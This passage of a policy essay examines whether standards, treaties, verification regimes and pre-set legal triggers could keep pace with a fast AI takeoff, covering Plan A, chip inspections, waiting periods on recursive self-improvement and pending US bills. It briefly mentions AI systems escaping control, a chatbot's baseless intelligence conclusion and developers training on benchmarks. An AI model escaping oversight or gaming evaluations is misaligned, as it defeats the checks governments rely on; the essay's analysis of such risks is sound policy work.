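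A government that started a similar code at the beginning of a three-year takeoff could have it in place for most of that time. In a fast takeoff, the new code would arrive near the end or too late, and the government would have to rely on the existing one.

### Tests go out of date first

How long a standard stays useful depends heavily on its subject. A process standard sets out what a company must do, whatever its systems are like. The code of practice, for example, gives developers between two and fifteen days to report a serious incident, depending on the harm. That deadline makes as much sense for next year's model as for this year's. The same is largely true of rules on who may copy a model's files or which records an outside auditor may see.

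Standards for particular tests age much faster. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, appeared in November 2023, when the best system tested on it answered 39 percent correctly. Ten months later, OpenAI's o1 model outscored scientists with doctorates on a subset of the questions. If ISO had begun turning GPQA into a standard on the day it appeared, even the 18-month schedule would have finished eight months after o1's result. At ten times the pace of progress, a model would have matched that result one month after GPQA appeared.

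Developers can also spoil a test by training on it, whether or not they mean to. To avoid this, the company Scale AI kept the questions private in DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it built with the US government's AI testing centre. Scale's policy chief, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026) that governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely shared ones. The questions concern procedures that could help someone make either a useful substance or a dangerous one. The best of about thirty advanced models got roughly 67 percent right. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could be dangerous.

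DualChem, the partnership's first benchmark, came out 20 months after the partnership was announced. It has no pass mark, so officials have to decide how much help with chemistry is too much before it can work as a standard.

Process standards have weaknesses too. A company can report every incident on time and still build a dangerous system. As progress speeds up, more can also change within a fifteen-day reporting deadline. A sensible compromise is to put the process in the standard and the tests in a separate list. The standard could require developers to run the listed tests on every new internal model, and a public testing body could replace the tests without another vote on the standard. This arrangement would work at most takeoff speeds if the testing body had enough skilled staff and access to the models.

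### Testing in the United States

The American testing centre is poorly equipped for that job. The centre, formerly the AI Safety Institute, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, within the Commerce Department. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The government hired and fired a director within days in April, the next one resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent agency now runs it as well.

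CAISI has stopped publishing its assessments of AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that politicians will alter or bury the centre's findings, while others think closer ties to the president could bring it more money and influence. The centre relies heavily on industry for its work on standards. NIST, its parent agency, promises voluntary guidelines to support industry-led standards under its *AI Agent Standards Initiative*.

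A separate federal effort has moved much faster. President Trump's June 2026 order on assessing models before release also told security agencies to set a threshold for which models are covered. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House finalised its testing framework in August but had not released it. Two months is quick enough even for a fast takeoff, and keeping the tests classified makes it harder for developers to train on them.

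But outsiders can't find mistakes in the standard. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It recommends using federally funded research centres, which have staff with security clearances and don't depend on developers for money. The tests also measure only the ability to carry out cyberattacks, so a model that was exceptionally good at AI research but mediocre at hacking might fall below the threshold, even though it could do more to speed up a takeoff.

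### When developers write the standard

Leading developers often set a standard before any committee does. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied its safety measures to the dangerous abilities of its models. OpenAI published a similar policy three months later, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. By the end of September 2025, two years after Anthropic's policy and without a standards committee's involvement, California had passed a law requiring large developers to publish such policies.

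Companies are especially quick to adopt one another's standards when doing so improves their products. In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting AI systems to tools and data, and OpenAI adopted it four months later. Safety standards usually add costs, so a company has less reason to copy a strict one. A company can also weaken its own safety standards. OpenAI's April 2025 policy allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, which in a close race is when those requirements would matter most.

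Critics of formal standards bodies also accuse them of letting companies write their own rules. CADE's *EU Ombudswoman investigates transparency in AI standards process* describes a complaint that CEN and CENELEC do not have to publish the names of the people drafting the AI standards or the minutes of their meetings, and that the Commission had not ensured a balance of interests. Late standards have already postponed some companies' duties, so an expert who works for such a company may have little reason to hurry. Nobody has shown that anyone stalled on purpose, but outsiders would find it hard to tell without names or minutes.

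The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration, because the Commission reviews the content of standards before approving them and was working to involve more civil society groups. The ombudsman still urged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness. The decision came 16 months after the complaint, so in a fast takeoff it would have come too late to change who wrote the standards.

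Excluding AI companies from writing the standards would exclude many of the people who understand the newest systems. If the takeoff happened inside the companies, almost nobody else would have seen those systems. The faster the takeoff, the more a government would have to rely on standards that developers had written for themselves.

### The Data Encryption Standard

The US government has replaced an ageing technical standard in an orderly way before. In 1977 it adopted the Data Encryption Standard, or DES, a method for scrambling data that banks soon used widely. Its 56-bit keys had about 72 quadrillion possible values. That same year the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine could try them all in about a day.

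In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found a DES key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. NIST, the US government's standards agency, had announced its plans to replace DES 18 months earlier, in January 1997, and had invited designs from anyone in the world that September. It accepted fifteen entries, published them, and asked cryptographers to break them. The competing teams had an incentive to find flaws in each other's designs. In October 2000 NIST chose a Belgian entry, which became the Advanced Encryption Standard, or AES, in November 2001.

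The replacement of DES went smoothly largely because experts could see its weakness coming. They knew how many possible keys it had and could follow the falling price of computing, and the government reviewed the standard every five years. Users also had a stopgap called Triple DES, which applied DES three times and let banks keep much of their equipment. The open contest to choose a successor helped people trust the result after years of suspicion about the NSA's secret part in DES.

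NIST also gave the new standard much longer keys than it needed at the time. If the cost of trying a key halves every 18 months, each extra bit adds 18 months of protection. The shortest AES key has 72 more bits than a DES key, enough for another 108 years. If computing improved ten times faster, those bits would still add about 11 years. But longer keys protect only against attackers who try every key, and automated research might find a mathematical shortcut.

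AI regulators could copy the early start and the open contest, but the contest took almost five years from announcement to standard. They would also have much less warning, because nobody can calculate when a test of dangerous abilities will stop being useful. Giving a model an outdated test three times doesn't make the test harder, so regulators would also need a different stopgap.

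## Can treaties be agreed, checked and kept during a takeoff?

A government that makes its own AI developers slow down gives foreign ones a chance to overtake them. A treaty can remove that risk if every country near the frontier of AI accepts the same limits and can check that the others obey them. But arms control treaties usually take years to negotiate, and in a fast takeoff a country might gain a decisive lead by cheating for only weeks.

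### From first talks to first inspection

Governments first negotiate and sign a treaty. Enough of them must then ratify it for it to enter into force, and inspections or limits begin only after that. The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles of intermediate range, New START limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, and the Montreal Protocol restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

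| Stage | INF Treaty | New START | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| First talks to signature | 6 years (1981–87) | 11 months (2009–10) | 9 months (1986–87) |
| Signature to entry into force | 6 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| Entry into force to first inspections or limits | 1 month | 2 months | 6 months |
| Total | 6 years 7 months | 1 year 11 months | 2 years 7 months |

If a fast takeoff had begun with the first round of talks, it would have ended before any of these treaties took effect. New START was quick partly because it reused many definitions and inspection procedures from START I, which had taken nine years to negotiate and more than three to enter into force. People negotiating an AI treaty have no earlier one to reuse in this way.

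Responding to a breach can take even longer. The United States publicly accused Russia in July 2014 of testing a missile that the INF Treaty banned, and left the treaty in August 2019. Emissions of CFC-11, a chemical banned by the Montreal Protocol, began rising unexpectedly around 2013. Scientists reported the rise in 2018 and traced much of it to eastern China a year later, and emissions then fell quickly. The six-year delay did limited damage because the ozone layer recovers over decades, but an entire takeoff could take less than six years.

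Talks among many countries can take even longer. In November 2026, after 13 years of discussion at the United Nations, governments agreed to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that all 128 countries in the talks had to consent to any decision. Some objected to the word "negotiate", so the countries agreed to "elaborate" an instrument over the next two years. Most wanted it to be legally binding, but the United States and Russia, which have the technology, were reluctant.

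If the talks finish on time and produce a binding protocol, it might take effect in late 2031. That assumes ratification takes three years, as it did for the convention's last protocol, which covers unexploded munitions.

A treaty about a takeoff wouldn't need 128 countries at first, because most of the world's AI computing is in the United States and China. Two governments can also skip ratification by making a political commitment. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was such a commitment, and it took effect six months after the parties announced it. But the next American president abandoned it in 2018 without needing anyone's approval.

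### When does cheating pay?

Suppose two equally advanced countries agree to hold AI progress at its old pace. Each values the outcome at 50 if both comply and at 100 if it cheats and gains a decisive lead. If its rival detects the cheating and stops it in time, the race resumes, which the cheater values at 20. If p is the chance that the cheater gains its lead before its rival stops it, the expected value of cheating is 100p + 20(1 − p), which is more than 50 when p is above 37.5 percent.

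A cheater's chance of building a decisive lead before it is stopped depends on how fast it can move. If it secretly advances at s times the old pace, it gains s − 1 months of progress on its rival every month. If a decisive lead is 12 months of progress, building it takes 12/(s − 1) months. If the rival is equally likely to find and stop the breach in any week, and takes T months on average, the cheater's chance of finishing first is e^(−12/((s − 1)T)).

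| Cheater's pace | Time needed for the lead | Chance of success if T is 6 months | Chance of success if T is 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 12 months | 14% | under 0.1% |
| 5 times | 3 months | 61% | 5% |
| 10 times | 6 weeks | 80% | 26% |
| 25 times | 2 weeks | 92% | 61% |

With these payoffs, a party gains by cheating roughly when its rival takes longer on average to find and stop a breach than the cheater takes to build its lead. If the rival needs six months, keeping the agreement is the better choice at twice the old pace but not at five times. If the rival needs one month, keeping it is still better at ten times the old pace but not at 25.

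The size of the decisive lead matters just as much. In a slow takeoff, a country might need to be five years ahead before its rival could no longer recover. A cheater moving at twice the old pace would need five years to gain that lead, so even inspectors who took a year to find the breach would have a very good chance of stopping it.

An existing lead also makes cheating more attractive, so inspections that deter the country behind may fail to deter the leader. With a seven-month lead, like the recent American one over China, a country would need to gain only five more months to be twelve months ahead, which takes 17 days at ten times the old pace. If its rival needed a month on average to stop it, it would have a 57 percent chance of success, so it would gain by cheating. The country behind would have to make up the seven months and then gain twelve, and its chance would be 12 percent.

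### Could fear speed up an agreement?

A fast takeoff might also make governments much more willing to agree, if they could see it happening. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as threats that led even rivals to cooperate fairly quickly. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963, eight months after the missile crisis, and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests that August. Seventeen days after the 2001 attacks, the UN Security Council ordered every country to cut off terrorists' money.

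Fear can change the payoffs as well as the timetable. If both governments believe that a rushed takeoff has an even chance of killing everyone, winning in the example is worth only 50, and cheating is never better than keeping the agreement, even without inspections. But a government that fears its rival more than the technology may respond to the same event by speeding up. Chan and colleagues warn that the prospect of one state turning a modest lead into a decisive one could tempt others to take or threaten pre-emptive action.

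Negotiators had also been working on a test ban since 1958. They finished quickly in 1963 partly because of that work and partly because they left out underground tests, which they could not agree how to inspect. Two frightened governments could probably sign a short AI agreement within months if it limited only things they already knew how to check. But an internal takeoff might not frighten them until it was nearly over.

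### How inspectors could check

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that a developer did the computing it declared, that this work followed the rules, that known data centres did no undeclared work, and that nobody has a hidden data centre. A cheater will exploit whichever task inspectors do worst, so excellent monitoring of known sites achieves little if a country can hide a large data centre.

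Counting chips is the easiest place to start. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), inspectors could immediately visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that they stay there, if governments let them in. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates physical inspection as ready for use, but notes that it is labour-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring. Governments could practise on a smaller scale first. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests checking exported chips with remote video inspections, including walkthroughs that an auditor directs, and later using the same methods for international agreements.

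A chip count can't show what the chips are doing. To check that, inspectors could measure a data centre's power use, estimate how much computing it did, and compare the estimate with the developer's declared jobs. The main weakness of power readings is their margin of error. If inspectors could estimate a country's computing only to within 10 percent, a country with a million chips could hide the work of 100,000 of them. Inspectors could also rerun random pieces of a declared training run to see whether they get the same results, or attach devices to the network that record a sample of the data passing between chips.

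Developers would also worry that inspectors might steal their models. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a neutral data centre that the countries build and guard together. During training, the developer's equipment produces a short code from the data, and altering the data would change the code. The developer later brings the data to the neutral site, where the code shows that it is the original. Computers there run the agreed tests, and only the results leave the building.

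Much of this equipment doesn't exist yet. Harack and colleagues judge that countries could not verify compliance with rules on data centre computing in 2025, but could after five years of serious effort, and perhaps sooner. They think monitoring devices outside the chips might take as little as several months of focused work. New security features inside the chips would take several years, because companies would have to design them and then replace much of the existing stock. Baker and colleagues add that precise monitoring might need one device for every chip, which means making and installing millions. Using one per server rack would be quicker but less accurate.

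These estimates allow for some unfavourable conditions. Harack and colleagues assume that developers can train a large model across many small data centres, and that algorithms may improve rapidly. Some computing could still escape oversight. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of methods for tracking and controlling chips, leaves out consumer graphics cards. Harack and colleagues say the best of these cards are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips.

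Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need the least preparation. Countries could let employees see what their employer had declared, give them regular private meetings with inspectors, and reward accurate reports. Baker and colleagues think these measures could reveal any kind of violation, because large AI projects involve many people and a conspiracy of thousands is hard to keep secret. They are less confident about small projects, which need few accomplices.

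Governments could rely on insiders to reveal treaty breaches sooner than they could use any other method of checking, but this would become less reliable as a takeoff went on, because AI systems would replace the people who might talk. A breach that needs 2,000 researchers today might need 20 once AI does most of the research. That is when governments would most need the technical methods to be ready.

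Governments would still have to decide how to respond to unclear evidence. Baker and colleagues describe increasingly severe steps, from asking for an explanation, through closer inspections and temporary pauses at data centres, to partial penalties. Taking them in that order makes sense in a slow takeoff. If a cheater needs only six weeks to win, governments would do better to pause the suspicious computers first and investigate while those computers are off.

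### The AI Futures Project's Plan A

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) is the most detailed proposal for an agreement between the United States and China. In the scenario, which the forecasters recommend rather than predict, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, explains how the agreement would work.

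The governments first take joint control of new chips by sending auditors to the few companies that design and make them. Next, they trace existing chips through customer records and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect. The planners think this would account for 98.5 percent of all chips, and that the monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare. The two countries then raise a shared limit on AI capabilities together. In the mid-2030s they hold it at the level of the best human experts for about a decade, while AI systems work on making superintelligence safe.

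The planners assume that each side will cheat as much as it can. They estimate that a country would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion with the 1.5 percent of its chips it could hide. This estimate depends heavily on how well the two sides can find the other 98.5 percent. Epoch AI's estimate of the chips smuggled into China spans a range of more than a million H100-equivalents, while 1.5 percent of China's stock at the end of 2025 would be only about 30,000. Customer records and inspections inside China should reduce the uncertainty, but smugglers have already falsified records and fooled inspectors.

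The agreement also has to last. Astral Codex Ten cites the START treaties, which held for decades before Russia suspended New START in 2023, and the Iran deal, which lasted barely two years. The planners therefore want the work finished within a decade or two. By then, better chips and algorithms might also let someone build a dangerous system on a university's computers, and inspectors could not monitor every computer of that size.

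Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that Plan A would make a breakdown of the deal much more dangerous. Under the plan, countries hold back software progress but keep adding chips, so total computing grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The planners estimate that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, an explosion that would have lasted a year could take about two weeks, and in 2040 it could take less than a day. Forethought leans towards limiting new chips instead and letting software improve slowly. Countries could add more chips later if that proved safer, but they would be very reluctant to destroy chips they already had.

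Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" in case the treaty breaks down. American data centres would be in places such as Mongolia, within easy reach of Chinese forces, and Chinese data centres would be in places such as Canada. Each country's chips would also stop working without regular encrypted messages from the other. If one side cheated, the other could destroy the cheater's data centres and stop sending the messages.

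Forethought doubts that the wronged country would carry out this threat. The fear of retaliation that deters nuclear attacks would here discourage China from destroying American data centres after a US breach, because the United States would then destroy China's. To prevent quick rebuilding, the two countries would also have to destroy each other's chip factories and robots, which by then could make up most of the physical economy. If the wronged country hesitated for a few days, the cheater might win.

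The arrangement could also provoke the attacks it is supposed to prevent. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that deliberately exposed data centres invite seizure or sabotage, and that a country might strike first during a false alarm for fear of losing its own data centres. He also thinks the planners treat the host countries as convenient locations instead of governments with their own interests.

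*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique posted on LessWrong, objects that Plan A has almost no procedure for settling disputes short of destruction. In one episode, the two countries disagree about a method that lets AI learn on the job, and their presidents shout and bargain until they agree to ban it. The critique also doubts that China, which it puts about eight months behind, would accept such an invasive deal to avoid defeat. One of the planners replied that even this loose arrangement would be better than the present situation, but conceded that China would have less reason to sign if it were catching up. The United States would then have more reason to sign, since the side falling behind usually wants a deal more.

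Plan A suits a moderate or slow takeoff that the governments see coming. Preparing the technology alone would take one to two years, and the governments would also need time to negotiate and to move the chips. The plan would hardly help if the first clear sign of danger came six months before the end.

### Deterrence without a treaty

Countries could also threaten one another without signing anything. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which a state that tries to dominate the others through AI can expect them to sabotage its project. Rivals could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. The three think this already describes the situation major powers face. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls Plan A's threat of destruction a version of the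 same idea.

Deterrence of this kind takes almost no time to set up, so it is one of the few international levers that could work in a fast takeoff. But a state still has to discover the project before it succeeds. Radar can detect a missile launch within minutes, whereas the evidence of a takeoff might be a disputed estimate of how quickly a company's internal models are improving. As the LessWrong critique points out, nuclear deterrence would work much less well if it depended on a divided panel of experts agreeing that someone had launched.

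In a slow takeoff, a rival might improve its AI a little every month, and no single improvement may seem worth an attack on a nuclear power. A fast takeoff would make the danger more obvious but leave less time to confirm it, so a government might attack a harmless project. Even a successful attack might only delay the project if its developers had kept copies of their models elsewhere. In the payoff example, sabotage that delayed the cheater by several months would help a great deal, but only if the victim used the time to reach an agreement or catch up.

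### The contacts of autumn 2026

The United States and China have so far agreed to talk about AI but not to limit it. President Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reports that the two sides agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents, hold an AI dialogue in November and speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*.

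Economic officials had held preparatory talks in New York, where they discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The published texts use different terms. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as referring to "SI incidents", after President Trump's preferred term "super intelligence", and the Chinese government as referring to "AI incidents".

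A near miss may have added some urgency to the New York talks. In a commentary for the Chinese site Huxiu, Wang Zhiyuan (2026) recounts a CNN story about an American intelligence analyst who used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship during the conflict with Iran that spring. The chatbot wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. American forces were preparing to board it when a senior analyst reread the intelligence report and found it baseless. CNN published the story two days before the talks, though neither government has linked the two.

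Two days after the summit, Wang described the incident channel as still a concept. The governments had not settled who would decide whether an incident was serious enough to report, and China did not want the United States to set that threshold alone. Chip export controls were not on the agenda. Amodei wants to keep those controls and has welcomed the hotline.

The first hotline between Washington and Moscow began working ten weeks after the two sides agreed on it, so a similar hotline for AI could be ready even for a fast takeoff. It would help most with accidents, such as an AI agent breaking into a foreign network, which one side could explain before the other retaliated. It would do little to deter cheating on a treaty, because a government that was secretly speeding up its AI development would have no reason to use it.

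### SALT I and the Montreal Protocol

SALT I, the first agreement to limit American and Soviet long-range missiles, shows what can happen when negotiators limit the wrong thing. Talks began in November 1969 and ended in May 1972 with a five-year freeze on the number of missile launchers (silos and submarine tubes). Each country could count the other's launchers by satellite, so neither had to admit inspectors.

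By then a launcher was a poor measure of destructive power. The United States had tested missiles that carried several warheads, each with its own target, and began deploying them in June 1970, during the talks. Both sides had proposed bans that spring. The American version required inspections that the Soviet Union rejected, and the Soviet version would have allowed the United States to keep its lead in testing. The final agreement did not limit the number of warheads per missile.

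American long-range warheads, including those on bombers, rose from about 5,700 in 1972 to about 9,200 in 1979. The Soviet total rose from about 2,500 to about 5,000. Both countries could add thousands of warheads without building more launchers. They first signed a treaty that reduced the number of warheads, START I, in 1991, 19 years after SALT I.

A treaty that limited only the number of AI chips could fail in the same way. Satellites and inspectors can count data centres and chips, but better algorithms let each chip do more, much as extra warheads let each missile do more. During a takeoff this could happen far faster. If algorithms became ten times as efficient each year and progress then sped up tenfold, the same number of chips could do ten times as much after about five weeks.

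The Montreal Protocol avoided this problem by letting its members tighten its limits. In 1987 they agreed to halve their use of CFCs, the main chemicals that destroy ozone, by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 industrialised countries decided to stop using them by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. A two-thirds majority can make such changes for chemicals the protocol already covers. The changes bind every member six months after formal notice, without a new treaty or ratification. Adding a new chemical still requires an amendment that each country must ratify.

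Governments could write an AI treaty the same way, with the limits listed in an annex that a committee can change. They would probably find it harder to agree on changes than they did with CFCs, because only a few companies made most of the world's CFCs and nobody could gain a decisive advantage over a rival by secretly making more. The largest producer, DuPont, was also developing substitutes it could sell. In a fast takeoff, the six-month wait before a new limit took effect would have to be much shorter.

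## Can rules and powers prepared in advance act in time?

A government can respond faster if it has already decided what to do. It can pass a law that names a trigger, such as a measurement exceeding a set threshold, and the response that must follow. Officials then only have to notice the trigger and act.

American banking law has worked this way since 1991. When a bank's capital, which absorbs its losses, falls below a set level, regulators must restrict the bank's growth and demand a plan to restore the capital. If the capital falls to 2 percent of the bank's assets, they normally have to take the bank over within 90 days. Because Congress set these responses in advance, a failing bank has less chance to persuade its regulators to wait.

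A law can also create a standby power and leave an official to decide when to use it. Suppose a new law takes 18 months to pass, an official with a standby power takes a month to decide, and any response takes two weeks to carry out. If AI advanced at ten times its old pace, it would make over 15 years' worth of progress before a response under the new law was complete, 15 months' worth under the standby power, and five months' worth under an automatic trigger. These figures leave out the time it takes to notice the danger, which in an internal takeoff could be the longest step.

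### What to prepare first

Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare measures now and activate them as evidence comes in, because progress in an intelligence explosion would move too fast for normal policymaking. Their three priorities are to see how far companies have automated AI research, to develop ways to constrain that automation, and to prepare society for its effects.

Officials can't respond to a trigger unless they know it has been reached. Chan and colleagues propose that companies report standard figures, such as the share of research contributions that AI produces and how quickly algorithms are becoming more efficient. They also propose funding outside organisations to take measurements. The strictest duties would fall on companies whose systems are the best at AI research or exceed some threshold of research ability.

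Governments could require a company to meet certain conditions, such as reliable monitoring of the AI systems doing the work, before it expands automated research. Chan and colleagues also want each government to decide whether and how it would deter another country from expanding automated research, and to rehearse an intelligence explosion in war games.

The third priority, adaptation, includes emergency plans for mass job losses, international crises and AI systems that escape control. Some of this work, such as defence against biological attack, has to start before a trigger. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient. Defenders have a better chance of keeping up in cybersecurity, where attack and defence are both mostly digital.

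Chan and colleagues offer most of these measures as options to consider and don't say where any trigger should be set. Their group includes employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, which the measures would affect.

### A waiting period for new models

One of the most specific triggers proposed so far comes from the head of a company that would have to obey it. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve AI more slowly so that work on its risks can keep up. In November, he outlined a proposed federal law.

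The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Parekh. They would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models and could block internal training as well as releases. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies. A company could not train or deploy a model above certain capability levels unless its safety and security had improved to match.

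The remaining principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Häggström (2026) quotes the passage in full in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. A company that trained a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" could not use it to improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could make the wait much longer. Amodei sees recursive self-improvement as a spectrum from AI that writes code for filtering data to AI that builds its own successor without any human understanding, and proposes the wait as a way to draw a line between them.

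A California bill introduced in December includes a delay of this kind, and Anthropic has already adopted a shorter wait than Amodei recommends. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it in research meant to make later models more capable, though it can still use it for safety and security work. Anthropic enforces the rule itself and calls it an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) links the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 to pressure from investors. The company also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. That is a long time when the leading American companies are, in Amodei's words, "rarely more than a few months apart" (Constantin, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*,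 2026).

If AI were progressing twice as fast as before, a 90-day wait would span as much progress as used to take 180 days. At ten times the old pace, it would span 900 days' worth, or about two and a half years. But most of that progress would still happen during the wait, because the company's researchers, computers and older models would keep working. The company would lose only the extra speed that the new model could have given it.

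Suppose the new model would double the speed of research. The work the company does in 90 days with the old model would take 45 days with the new one, so the company loses 45 days. It loses 15 days if the new model would make research a fifth faster, and 81 days if it would make research ten times faster.

In a fast takeoff, a company could finish its next model before the wait on the current one had ended. In a hypothetical takeoff with six generations of models, each of which doubles the speed of research, the company needs 30 days to build each model if there is no wait. A wait forces it to build each model partly or wholly with older ones, which take at least twice as long to do the same work.

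| Waiting period | Length of the takeoff |
|---|---|
| None | 6 months |
| 14 days | 7 months |
| 60 days | 12 months |
| 90 days | 14 months |

If each generation took a year instead of 30 days, the same 90-day wait would lengthen a six-year takeoff by only about nine months. So a wait, like a cap on research computing, makes the greatest proportional difference to a fast takeoff.

Häggström, who wants Anthropic to stop altogether, made a similar calculation for the 14-day version. He assumed six more generations before humans lose control and no progress during the waits, which gives 84 extra days. If older models kept working at half the speed, the gain would be 42 days. He finds this so small that the offer left him nearly speechless, and he objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait unless competitors do too.

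The wait could be worth more than the days it adds, because safety researchers could use the new model during it. If the model doubled their speed too, they would do 180 days of work in 90 while capabilities research stayed at its old speed. This depends on keeping the two kinds of research apart, which would be as hard here as under a cap on research computing. A company could also save up experiments for the new model and run them all on day 91 to recover some of the lost time.

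### California's plan and the bills in Congress

In September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to recommend stronger AI safety laws within two months. They published their plan on 18 November. Under the plan, as described in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set safety standards itself and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Companies would have to prepare verified procedures for shutting down their models, and in an emergency the state could order them to shut the models down immediately. The state could also cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement.

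Both the shutdown order and the cap are standby powers, so officials would still have to decide when an emergency had begun and where to set the cap. Companies would be able to carry out a shutdown order quickly because they would already have built and tested the means to do so.

California must first turn the plan into law. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that the next governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office.

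State senator Josh Becker introduced a bill on 7 December that would make companies wait before using new models for AI research. According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it would also limit the share of computing used for that research, set minimum spending on safety and security, and possibly restrict how fast or how far capabilities could advance. The government would adjust the limits over time.

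*California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) explains that a new California law usually takes effect the following January. A bill passed in 2027 would normally start to apply in January 2028, unless two-thirds of the legislature voted to treat it as urgent. If AI kept advancing at twice the old pace, the progress between now and then would equal about two years of progress at the old pace.

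The state's existing audit laws are slower still. One sets up a voluntary scheme for approving auditors, and the state has until May 2027 to publish the criteria. The other creates a register of AI auditors from 2029. A takeoff that began today and lasted two years would be over before the register opened. Neither law requires developers to accept an audit.

In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill requiring the developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut them down promptly, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. Two years later he is asking for a stronger version. A new law might spend its first months in court, because the federal Justice Department has a task force that challenges state AI laws.

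Representative Lori Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, report that it now treats recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk and sets minimum federal rules that states could exceed. They think people who have given up on legislation did so too early, even if AI systems that can train their own successors arrive as soon as next summer.

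Other members of Congress want to ban recursive self-improvement. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reports that Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Such a ban would have to define recursive self-improvement, though it wouldn't require measuring how fast AI is progressing. Because AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies, a loose definition would outlaw ordinary work. A narrow one might cover nothing until AI could build its successor alone.

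In *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, Kornbluh (2026) describes several more limited federal proposals. One, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would make the biggest AI companies maintain a reliable way to shut down their strongest models. A bill from Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs would have government-chosen testers check a model before its release or broad internal use, so it would cover some systems that are never sold. Senator Mark Kelly would ask technical and security agencies to define levels of hazard and the safeguards each level requires, as health officials do for laboratories that handle germs. The agencies would have six months to publish them, so a six-month takeoff could be over by the time they did.

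None of these federal bills has become law, and any of them would need President Trump's signature or two-thirds of both houses.

Kornbluh suggests holding agencies to such deadlines by writing a default rule into the law that takes effect if they miss them. Congress tried this in 1984, when it told the Environmental Protection Agency to set treatment standards for hazardous waste. If the agency missed the final deadline in May 1990, companies could no longer bury the remaining kinds of waste at all. The agency issued its standards in time. An AI law could likewise bar companies from using new models in AI research until the testing rules were ready. Developers would then have a reason to press officials to finish.

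### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators who work inside a company can shorten the time it takes to notice a trigger. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff much the same access as its employees have, and likened them to the examiners that regulators station in large banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited publication rights.

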